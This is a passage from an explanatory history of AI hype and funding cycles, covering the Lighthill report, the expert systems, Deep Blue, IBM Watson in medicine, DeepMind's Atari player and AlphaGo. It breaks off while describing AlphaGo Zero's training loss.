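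Lighthill's report directly addressed overpromising. He quoted letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised comparing such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out. The researchers he found more realistic were right not to expect highly general learning systems in the 20th century.

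Donald Michie, who founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their views, although the US effort was at least twenty times as large as Britain's. Michie also thought it odd to call robots the link between automation and brain research. He compared them to wind tunnels, which are useful for testing theories of aerodynamics but are not theories themselves. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that category B was basic research into how intelligent behaviour is possible, with its own aims. McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

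The council may have wanted a negative answer. It was worried about costs, and Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) credits the historian Jon Agar with showing that Lighthill received "quite a strong steer" about what the report should find. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, writing that the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the council wanted to cut funding before Lighthill made his argument about disappointed hopes. Lighthill may still have fully believed that argument. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, traces the argument to Lighthill's lifelong conviction that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

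The British academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued at a few universities, and large-scale funding returned only in 1983.

### American defence money, and the case against a first winter

In the 1960s DARPA, then called ARPA, reportedly gave AI research more money than all other sponsors worldwide combined. MIT and Stanford received the largest share, without having to compete formally or commit to specific results. Congress then restricted the agency to research with a direct military purpose. Haigh dates this law to 1973, while other histories cite the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. The restriction came from Vietnam-era worries about the military's power over university research. It applied to other fields too, so AI laboratories would have lost some of their freedom even if they had kept all their promises.

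According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, broken promises also mattered. He told the writer Daniel Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA too much, fallen short, and then promised even more, because they felt they couldn't offer less in a new proposal than in the previous one. Moravec said people at the agency talked of teaching some of the researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. In the mid-1970s DARPA also ended a $3 million-a-year contract for speech understanding at Carnegie Mellon University. The agency had hoped for a system that could respond to a pilot's voice, but the one it got could recognize English only if the words came in a particular order.

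Ron Ohlander of DARPA gave a milder account of the speech programme at a 1984 panel discussion, published as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*. He thought the agency had given it up for newer projects, and he said that most of the AI programme had survived. Ohlander had not been at DARPA at the time and was repeating what colleagues had told him, so neither his account nor Moravec's is conclusive.

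Haigh argues that the "first AI winter" is largely a later invention. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society:

| Date | SIGART members |
|---|---|
| 1969 | about 620 |
| 1973, when the Lighthill report came out | 1,241 |
| Mid-1978 | 3,500 |

The society as a whole grew by less than 50% over the same nine years. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

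These figures measure interest in AI rather than funding, since people can join a society without having a grant. Haigh accepts that a few prominent laboratories may have suffered, and suggests that their researchers shaped how the field remembers the decade. The 1984 panel gives him some support, since the speakers discussed an AI winter as something that might come, not something they had lived through. The evidence points more to separate cuts to American translation research, British AI and some of DARPA's larger contracts than to one general collapse. Plaat's remark that funding almost disappeared is true of machine translation, but not of AI as a whole.

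### The expert-systems boom

Lighthill had praised one AI program, Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He thought it succeeded because its designers had built so much detailed knowledge of chemistry into it. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, one of those designers, later promoted the same approach for other kinds of expertise.

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from a specialist. A knowledge engineer interviews the specialist and writes down rules such as "if these symptoms occur together, suspect this infection". A general program called the inference engine then applies the rules to test cases. When a conclusion is wrong, the engineer traces the rules that led to it and asks the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional's judgement.

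The best-known example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned customers' orders into complete specifications for VAX computers, and its first version had 480 rules. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985, companies around the world were spending over a billion dollars on AI.

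Governments joined in, largely out of fear of Japan. In the early 1980s Japan launched the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build a new kind of computer that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the US in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US spent heavily on expert systems. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme, which covered AI and other kinds of computing, and DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. DARPA promised Congress direct military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. According to Haigh, the plan assumed that existing AI techniques were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware.

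### The 1984 panel

Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) opened the 1984 panel by describing "deep unease" among experienced researchers. He sketched a worst case for the next five years, which some people were already calling the "AI Winter". He did not expect it, or even a milder version, to happen, but most of it did.

| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
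| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government leaves computing | The project missed its original goals, but lasted into the 1990s |
| Every startup fails | Most companies selling Lisp products, described below, had failed by the early 1990s |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field, but DEC was still maintaining its systems in 1989 |
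| Nobody can get money for AI, and researchers rename their projects | Money became scarce in the US and Britain, but AI funding in South Korea rose |

On the panel, Roger Schank of Yale worried that large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. When these groups disappointed, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to senior officials at the Pentagon. Later accounts often credit the panel with predicting a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, but Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He also admitted that a colleague had been right to tell him, ten years earlier, that he was promising too much.

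John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He discussed four mistaken expectations: that AI systems could do almost anything, that people needed little training to build them, that every project would succeed, and that a finished system would never make mistakes. He thought customers would realize each expectation was wrong and carry on, as long as some of the systems were useful. When an audience member asked for successful expert systems other than his own, he named several but could not say how much most of them were used or how much money they saved.

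### Why the second boom ended

The market for specialized computers fell first. Programmers wrote many expert systems in Lisp, a programming language McCarthy had invented, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive machines designed to run it quickly. By 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could do the same work. A business worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. Hype may have attracted too many companies into this market, but it does not explain why customers left, because they would have had good reason to buy the cheaper computers even if every expert system had worked as promised.

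The market for expert-system software lasted longer. The software was meant to replace scarce experts, but it needed new experts to keep its rules up to date, and most customers could not find or afford them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, which few other companies could afford. John McDermott had considered this danger in 1984 when he discussed how much training people would need, but he did not take it seriously enough. Overpromising was more to blame here, because companies had bought the software on the understanding that such systems were easy to build.

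Funding fell at DARPA for several reasons. Haigh writes that speech recognition went well but other parts of Strategic Computing disappointed, and that budget cuts under President Reagan contributed. Roland and Shiman, whom he quotes, write in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that the agency's leaders chose "simply to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and move on to high-performance computing. Haigh does not mention the complaints from company presidents that Schank had feared.

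The unmet promises in both collapses did not necessarily cause the cuts. Early AI depended on a few rich sponsors because it needed expensive computers and had few products to sell. Haigh argues that researchers therefore had to persuade those sponsors that spectacular success was close. This dependence also meant that one agency could do great damage by changing its priorities. So overpromising and sudden cuts would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other. Overpromising probably did make the cuts deeper, by raising spending beforehand and giving funders a standard that the research could not meet, but changes in the law, tight budgets and cheaper computers better explain when many of the cuts came.

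Hype did not always end in collapse. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began as a bold idea whose practicality was in doubt, and they reached the market through startups with close ties to universities. They became standard in business, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the most successful companies in the world. Haigh adds that people also made overoptimistic predictions about computer graphics and scientific computing, but those fields eventually surpassed them. Expert systems differed in that most customers could not use them profitably.

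The expert-systems boom is a useful comparison for the dispute over games because XCON did real, profitable work, yet its success was a poor guide to what expert systems would do elsewhere. Like the chess programs of the time, XCON relied on knowledge that people had to supply by hand, and they had to start again for each new task.

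## 1997 to 2022: IBM's chess and quiz-show machines

IBM's Deep Blue also relied on knowledge that people supplied by hand, but it searched far more positions than earlier chess programs. Its 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov reopened the argument about what success at chess implies. IBM's next game-playing machine, Watson, won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then tried to sell Watson to hospitals, which tested whether skill at a game would carry over to practical work.

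### How Deep Blue worked

Feng-hsiung Hsu started the project that became Deep Blue in 1985 as a student at Carnegie Mellon and moved to IBM in 1989 with his colleague Murray Campbell. They used alpha-beta search, and Hsu designed a chip that generated moves and evaluated positions much faster than ordinary software could. In the 1997 machine, 30 general-purpose processors controlled 480 of these chips. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes it had for a typical move.

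With 35 legal moves in each position, plain minimax would examine 36 billion positions to look about seven moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. At best, pruning doubles that depth to almost fourteen. The slower 1996 version of Deep Blue came close. The project's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that it examined every move to a depth of 12 and followed some lines further. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list these extensions among the main reasons for the machine's success. Deep Blue was therefore mostly a Shannon type A program, with some type B search.

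Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 parts, many of which applied only to special kinds of position. The machine also used an opening book of about 4,000 positions and a larger database summarizing 700,000 grandmaster games. For endgames with five or fewer pieces, it could look up the exact result in stored tables.

After losing to Kasparov in 1996, IBM's team doubled the machine's speed but spent most of its effort on chess knowledge, according to the New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997). The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played position after position against Deep Blue and noted its mistakes, such as exchanging pawns too early when doing so would open a file for a rook. Joseph Hoane, a programmer, turned these observations into code, so that the evaluation function gave credit for a well-placed rook before the file was open. The team also tried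 to use software for comparing genetic sequences to make the machine recognize positions resembling ones from grandmaster games. This failed because a difference on one square can completely change a position.

### The matches against Kasparov

Deep Blue won the first game of the 1996 match in Philadelphia but lost to Kasparov 4–2. In the May 1997 rematch in New York, Deep Blue won 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov lost the deciding game after playing his opening moves in the wrong order.

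On the Elo scale, these scores correspond to a machine 120 points weaker than Kasparov in 1996 and about 60 points stronger in 1997. Extra speed explains little of that change. David Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn estimated that looking one move further ahead adds 50 to 70 points. By the arithmetic above, doubling the speed lets the machine look only about 0.4 of a move further, which adds 20 to 27 points. The rest may have come from Benjamin's lessons, but with only six games, luck could also explain much of it.

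Kasparov found Deep Blue's judgement harder to accept than its speed. He attributed one move to "the hand of God" and suspected that people had intervened, which IBM denied. His adviser Frederick Friedel tested Fritz, a commercial program running on a computer about a thousand times less powerful. It found 80% of Deep Blue's moves within a minute or two and most of the others after six to eight hours, but never found a few. Friedel concluded that the difference lay in the programming. His test can't establish this, because eight hours on a machine a thousand times slower equals less than half a minute on Deep Blue.

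In the first game of the rematch, a bug reportedly caused Deep Blue to play a random legal move, which Kasparov mistook for a sign of superior intelligence.

The Deep Blue team's forecasts had been too optimistic. In 1990, Hsu, Campbell and two colleagues published a graph that projected their machine would reach a rating of 3,200 by 1992, when Kasparov's rating was about 2,800. A player rated 400 points higher should score 91%, but Deep Blue scored 33% against Kasparov in 1996. Campbell told Horgan that readers had misinterpreted the graph, which assumed that trends would continue. The team had a measured trend to extrapolate, which Simon and Newell did not, but its projection was still years too early.

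### Fast calculation or the beginning of a mind

The engineers were modest about what their machine implied. "This chess project is not AI," Tan said in 1996. Campbell added that playing chess had no bearing on whether computers can think. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the press coverage with the engineers' technical paper on Deep Blue, which made no speculative claims about the future of AI.

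The columnist Charles Krauthammer went much further in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). He argued that Deep Blue had played the second game of the rematch so much like a person that it had passed the Turing test, though "for chess only". He thought that if enough calculation could turn into intuition, more of it might eventually produce consciousness, as larger and more complex brains had in evolution. He ended by imagining machines that surpass us in logic and perhaps have free will, but have no feelings. Despite his title, he was cautious about dates, and thought general intelligence might take decades more and self-awareness perhaps a few centuries after that.

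Krauthammer's argument depends on the machine's humanlike play having emerged by accident. He quoted Hoane as saying that the team had made no effort to emulate human thought and that the machine played "through sheer speed of calculation". But Benjamin and Hoane had spent months adding the kind of positional judgement that impressed observers, and Tan said that the team had programmed it "to play like a grandmaster". Hoane's remark was true in that the machine did not reason as people do, but its subtle play came partly from human knowledge programmed into it. That play is therefore poor evidence that quantity of calculation turns into quality by itself.

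Gelernter's *How Hard Is Chess*, written for Time during the rematch, took the opposite view from Krauthammer's. Gelernter argued that arithmetic does not require a mind, because a calculator can do it without one, even though no person can. He thought the same of chess, and said that simulating thought in general had proved much harder than solving a "sharply defined problem". He also found it conceivable that computers would one day be better than people at nearly everything and still have no minds. His position is therefore compatible with superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Much of the argument in 1997 was about consciousness, which is a separate question from what machines would be able to do.

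In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no pure chess program would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, considered this already disproved after the 1996 match. Deep Blue could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality", and could not say what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

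Hofstadter changed his mind about chess, saying "My God, I used to think chess required thought" in a New York Times report that also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He had a good reason, because he had learned how the machine played, though the change looks like the AI effect. Simon maintained in the same article that Deep Blue did think, since it rejected useless lines as people do. He admitted that in 1957, when he predicted a computer champion, he had not expected brute force to matter so much.

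MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* argues that the contrast between machine and human methods was overdrawn, because nobody knows how Kasparov's brain chooses a move and so there was no evidence that it works very differently from Deep Blue. That claim is too strong, since Kasparov considered at most three positions a second by Krauthammer's estimate, and a method that needs over 60 million times as many must differ in some important way.

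Many observers concluded that Deep Blue had won in 1997 through a special-purpose method, without any general ability. The win hardly surprised its makers. When Horgan asked in 1996 whether it was only a matter of time before Deep Blue beat Kasparov easily, everyone in the room nodded. They were counting on more and faster processors, which would have become available whether or not general intelligence was near, so the likelihood ratio for the win is close to 1.

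### McCarthy's complaint

In *AI as Sport*, published the month after the rematch, McCarthy called the match "a major sporting event" and the end of a long engineering effort. He compared computer chess to breeding racing flies and objected that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player. He took this as a measure of how poorly researchers understood intelligence. Programs spent most of their time repeatedly rejecting the same bad moves, he wrote, because they could not use a move's failure in one position to rule it out in similar ones.

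McCarthy wanted tournaments that limited computation, perhaps to one second a move on identical personal computers, so that programs could win only through better ideas. He was right that a program could beat a champion with much less computation than Deep Blue used. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 while examining about 8 million positions a second, 4% of Deep Blue's rate. It had better rules for deciding which lines to search, so competitive chess eventually produced some of the efficiency McCarthy had asked for.

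He also suspected that big companies found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. IBM's public relations manager told Horgan that chess was a perfect model for learning to use many processors at once. IBM may have had both motives, and its next project openly combined publicity with research.

### How Watson answered a question

IBM wanted a challenge as famous as Deep Blue but more clearly relevant to its business, according to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010). In a slide presentation with the same title (2010), Ferrucci, who led the project, called it "The Next Deep Blue" and listed healthcare among its possible uses.

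On *Jeopardy!*, three contestants compete to answer clues on almost any subject, and a wrong answer costs money. A contestant therefore has to judge how likely an answer is to be right before pressing the buzzer. Watson handled each clue in five steps:

1. It analysed the clue, looking for a word that gave the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling. It split complicated clues into parts.
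2. It searched stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. It had no access to the web during play.
3. Quick tests cut these to about 100.
4. It searched again for evidence about each remaining candidate, and more than 50 scoring programs rated that evidence.
5. It merged different names for the same answer, combined the scores into one estimate of confidence, and used that estimate to decide whether to buzz.

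For a clue about who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, Watson found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Scorers that counted shared words rated Ford and Nixon almost equally. Another scorer, which compared the grammar of the clue and the sentence, gave a higher rating to Nixon, who received the pardon. Watson used earlier questions with known answers to learn how much weight to give each scorer; IBM did not set the weights by hand.

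When the team first tried IBM's existing question-answering system on 500 clues, it got 13% right. By 2010 Watson attempted about 70% of clues and got about 85% of those right. Winning human contestants typically answered 40–50% of the clues, with 85–95% precision, but they could answer only when they beat two rivals to the buzzer, so the percentages answered are not directly comparable. Watson needed 2,500 processor cores to answer within seconds, since a single processor took two hours.

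Ferrucci (2013) recalls that Watson beat two of the show's champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, in January 2011 after almost four years of work. The producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions. The team had warned that a few games would not be a statistically meaningful measure of how well Watson answered questions. The team's tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are better evidence.

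Watson supported the argument from method better than Deep Blue did. Ferrucci and colleagues tried it on questions from TREC, a series of research competitions, and it got 51% right. After they added components for those questions and retrained the scoring, it got 67%. So the design could transfer to another task. But TREC questions were also short factual questions with known answers, and Watson needed a supply of such questions to adapt.

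### From the quiz to the clinic

In October 2013 IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced the Oncology Expert Advisor. It would apply Watson to the records of patients with leukaemia and lung cancer to advise doctors on care and help them match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016 and looked for other contractors, as Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reported.

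University of Texas auditors put the cost of MD Anderson's Watson project at more than $62.1 million. They found that MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017). A report carried by MacSurfer adds that Chin, who ran the project, arranged most of the agreements without competitive bidding. Some of these were with the consulting firm PwC, which was supposed to write a business plan for selling the resulting products. The auditors reviewed purchasing and did not judge whether the software worked, so their findings are stronger evidence of bad management than of bad technology.

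IBM meanwhile created a Watson Health division in 2015. It spent about $4 billion buying companies with medical data and software, including $1 billion on Merge Healthcare, which handled medical images, and $2.6 billion on Truven Health Analytics. It also sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had helped train.

Doctors' experience with that product varied. At Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, its recommendations agreed with those of a panel of cancer specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. For colon cancer at a South Korean hospital, agreement was only about 49%. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, Watson suggested treating a hypothetical lung cancer patient with severe bleeding with a drug that can cause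 serious bleeding. There was no report that the advice had harmed anyone. STAT also reported that the specialists had trained the product largely on invented cases instead of real patients' records.

### What changed between *Jeopardy!* and cancer

The advisor had worse data to work with than the *Jeopardy!* machine. A *Jeopardy!* clue contains everything a contestant needs, and in an early test the stored texts held the answers to over 90% of clues. Medical records may leave out important facts or scatter them across years of notes full of abbreviations. MD Anderson also changed its records system during the project, and the advisor did not work with the new one.

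Medical literature poses another difficulty for a system that weighs evidence from many texts. On the question of which country shares Chile's longest border, ordinary search scores favoured Bolivia over Argentina because Bolivia's border dispute with Chile had been in the news so often, but Watson's other scorers corrected this. In medicine, a single new trial can outweigh hundreds of older articles that recommend something else, and the system has to learn when this has happened.

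IBM could reasonably hope to solve these problems by buying data and improving its software. Defining a right answer was a deeper problem. Watson had learned to rank answers from thousands of clues whose answers everybody accepted, but cancer specialists often disagree about treatment. A patient's record contains the outcome of the treatment that doctors chose, but not what would have happened under another, so even a complete set of records would not show which treatment was best for each patient.

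For Watson for Oncology, IBM relied on the judgement of specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Like the expert systems of the 1980s, Watson needed experts to keep updating it. Relying on their judgement also made disagreement hard to interpret. A Korean doctor might reject a recommendation because it was wrong, or because local guidelines and insurance favoured another treatment.

The measure of success then failed too. Based on the 2010 figures, Watson would have answered about 60% of all clues correctly, got about 10% wrong and left the other 30% unanswered. That is good enough to win a quiz, where a contestant can skip hard clues and recover from mistakes, but doctors most need help with the hard cases, and a mistake can kill a patient. Watson for Oncology was usually measured by how often it agreed with specialists, which does not show that a product is useful either. A product that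 always agrees with a good doctor adds nothing to that doctor's decisions, although it might still help a hospital without specialists. IBM needed evidence that patients did better when their doctors used Watson.

The lack of right answers probably mattered most, because both the training and the measure of success depended on them. The TREC experiment had already indicated that Watson needed such answers, since it improved there by training on new questions with known answers.

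IBM defended the MD Anderson project as a research success and said the hospital could probably have put the system into use had it chosen to continue. It told STAT that it had kept improving Watson for Oncology with feedback from hospitals and new medical evidence. Before the quiz, its researchers had also cautioned that *Jeopardy!* did not "by any means close the book" on question answering. These are fair points, but the evidence about patients was still missing, and IBM had marketed Watson much more confidently than its researchers had written about it.

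In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Press reports put the price at a little over $1 billion, about a quarter of what IBM had spent on acquisitions for Watson Health. Much of what IBM sold came from those acquisitions and had little to do with the quiz machine, so the loss reflects IBM's expectations for Watson in medicine more than the technology that won *Jeopardy!*.

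## 2013 to 2017: from Atari games to AlphaGo Zero

When Watson moved from a quiz show to medicine, it lost its supply of questions with agreed answers. A program learning a game gets clear feedback because every game ends with a score or a winner, and it can play as many games as its owner can pay to run. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, used this feedback to train its best-known early programs.

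### The Atari player

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The program received only the picture on the screen, the changes in score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions. DeepMind reduced each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed the four most recent pictures to a neural network, because a single picture does not show which way a ball is moving.

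The network estimated a quantity called Q. For a situation s and an action a, Q(s, a) is the total future reward a player can expect after taking that action and then playing as well as possible. Correct values of Q satisfy an equation that links each situation to the next:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An untrained network's estimates do not satisfy this equation, and Q-learning moves them closer to satisfying it. After each action, the program uses its current estimates to calculate a target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′). It then adjusts the network to reduce (target − Q(s, a))². Suppose γ is 0.9 and the network's estimate for firing a shot is 2. If the shot scores 1 point and the best action in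 the next situation has an estimated value of 3, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the estimate for firing moves from 2 towards 3.7.

Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning could become unstable when a neural network made the estimates. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and the program's current actions determine which frames it trains on next, so it can get stuck in a feedback loop. DeepMind reduced both problems by storing the last million frames and training on random samples from them. To make the program explore, DeepMind had it act entirely at random at first, then gradually cut the share of random actions to 10%.

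DeepMind used the same network design, learning rule and settings for all seven games, with one exception. The program normally chose an action every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders it chose one every third frame because the lasers' blinking made them invisible to it at the usual interval. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the results support the argument from method but show no transfer between games.

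The human scores below come from an expert player after about two hours of practice at each game. The last column is calculated from the others and shows the program's improvement over random play as a percentage of the expert's improvement over random play.

| Game | Random play | Program | Human expert | Program's improvement relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
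| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The mean of the last column is 143% and the median is 53%, so whether the program played at a human level overall depends on which average is used. Mnih and colleagues attributed the three worst results to those games' need for long-term strategy.

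Other Atari games were harder still because they rarely award points. A program that explores by acting at random will hardly ever score, and without a score it has nothing to learn from. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) got better results on two such games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, by starting the program from positions that human players had reached. This restored some of the human help that DeepMind had removed.

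Programs soon matched or beat people at most of the other games. In March 2016, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an article mainly about Go, that the median score across Atari games was already well above human level, up from roughly human level around 2014 and 2015 (Brundage, 2016).

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. From 2006 the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many partly random games from it and counting the wins. This method needed no hand-made evaluation function, but it brought programs only to strong amateur level. AlphaGo combined it with two kinds of neural network.

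The policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. *AlphaGo* (McAllester, 2017) reports that it predicted the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group. Some of its inputs were facts chosen by people, such as how many stones a move would capture. These helped little, since accuracy was still 55.7% when the network saw only the position and the recent moves.

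A policy network can play Go without looking ahead, by choosing its most probable move. One such network beat GnuGo, a fairly strong program, in 97% of games, according to Zemel in *AlphaGo*. But AlphaGo's imitation network won only 11% of games against Pachi, a stronger program that did look ahead, as the computer scientist Sarah Dean notes in a review for her Cornell students (Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*).

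DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by self-play, in over a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This penalized good moves in lost games, but over so many games, good moves occurred more often in wins. The improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, still without any search.

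The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. To train it, DeepMind had the improved policy network play another 30 million games against itself, then trained the value network to predict each game's result from a single position. It used only one position per game because positions from the same game look alike and share a result, so a network trained on all of them could memorize games instead of learning to judge positions. The value network gave AlphaGo a quick and fairly reliable way to tell which player was ahead, which earlier Go programs had lacked.

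During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a search made up of many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree it has built so far, using the formula below to choose each one.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position, and the policy network gives each possible next move a probability.
3. It evaluates the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end. A much smaller network chooses the moves in that game, taking 2 microseconds for each.
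4. It uses this evaluation to update the average value of every move on the path, and adds one to each move's visit count.

In step 1, the program chooses the move a with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is now the average value of the simulations that passed through the move. P is the probability from the policy network, N(s) counts the visits to the position, and N(s, a) counts the visits to the move. The constant c sets how much the program explores. AlphaGo used 5, which was high for a Go program, according to Plaat.

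Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.4, an average value of 0.6 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 × 10/81, or about 0.85. Move B looks worse, with a probability of 0.1 and an average value of 0.5, but it has had only 4 visits. Its total is 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 × 10/5 = 1.5, so the next simulation tries B. If B's average stays at 0.5, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after ten more visits the search returns to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

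DeepMind took P from the original imitation network, even though the self-play version was stronger. Its explanation was that the imitation network gave weight to a wider range of moves, while the self-play version concentrated on one. Plaat still finds the choice surprising.

One of DeepMind's engineers called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program", and Dean largely agrees. The team combined standard methods from supervised learning, reinforcement learning and search at very large scale, with careful engineering. She thinks Go was technically difficult only because of its size. Its rules are exact, so a program can plan ahead without guessing what a move will do, and the only reward is the result at the end. But a program can be simple to describe without anyone fully understanding why it works. The roboticist Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had always found it mysterious how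 a network of about ten layers could stand in for such a deep search.

### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in London. It won all five formal games, though Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. DeepMind announced the result in *Nature* in January 2016. It claimed the first win by a program over a professional on a full-sized board, which it said people had thought at least a decade away. It also claimed a 99.8% win rate against other Go programs. DeepMind went beyond Go only at the end of the paper, where it made a cautious form of the argument from method, expressing hope that AI could now reach human level in other areas that had seemed intractable.

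Fan was far from the best player in the world. In March 2016, AlphaGo won 4–1 in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a much stronger player who had won 18 international titles.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, who almost unanimously said that no human would have played it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and later said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." DeepMind's engineers estimated the probability of a person playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this figure came from the imitation network, so it describes how strong players on the Go server behaved. AlphaGo chose the move despite this low probability because it ranked higher in the program's search and evaluations. That is good evidence that the program did more than copy people, but weaker evidence of creativity in any broader sense, since it was still comparing moves by their estimated chance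 of winning.

According to Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo*, AlphaGo led the fourth game by about ten points when Lee played move 78, wedging a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo's evaluation of the position became unreliable, and Lee won. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that the team cancelled its plans for the next day to look for a bug but found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of the developers, said the bug was that Lee had found an ingenious move. The selection formula suggests how a single move could make AlphaGo's evaluation unreliable. If the policy network gives an opponent's move a very low probability, the search spends few simulations on it and may not find a good reply.

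A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. That May it played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. According to 吳 (2026), in *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史*, Ke had put his chances against the program at 60–70%. He lost all three games and wept towards the end of the last.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, which described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. AlphaGo Zero replaced AlphaGo's separate networks with one that outputs both move probabilities and an estimate of the game's result. It also dropped the fast simulated games that AlphaGo had used to help evaluate positions.

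The network starts with random weights, so at first it plays at random. Training then repeats a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself, running a tree search of 1,600 simulations before each move. The share of visits that each move receives in the search becomes a new set of probabilities, π.
2. When a game ends, the program labels every position in it with the result, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
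3. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π, and v comes closer to z.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

The adjustment in step 3 reduces a loss function:

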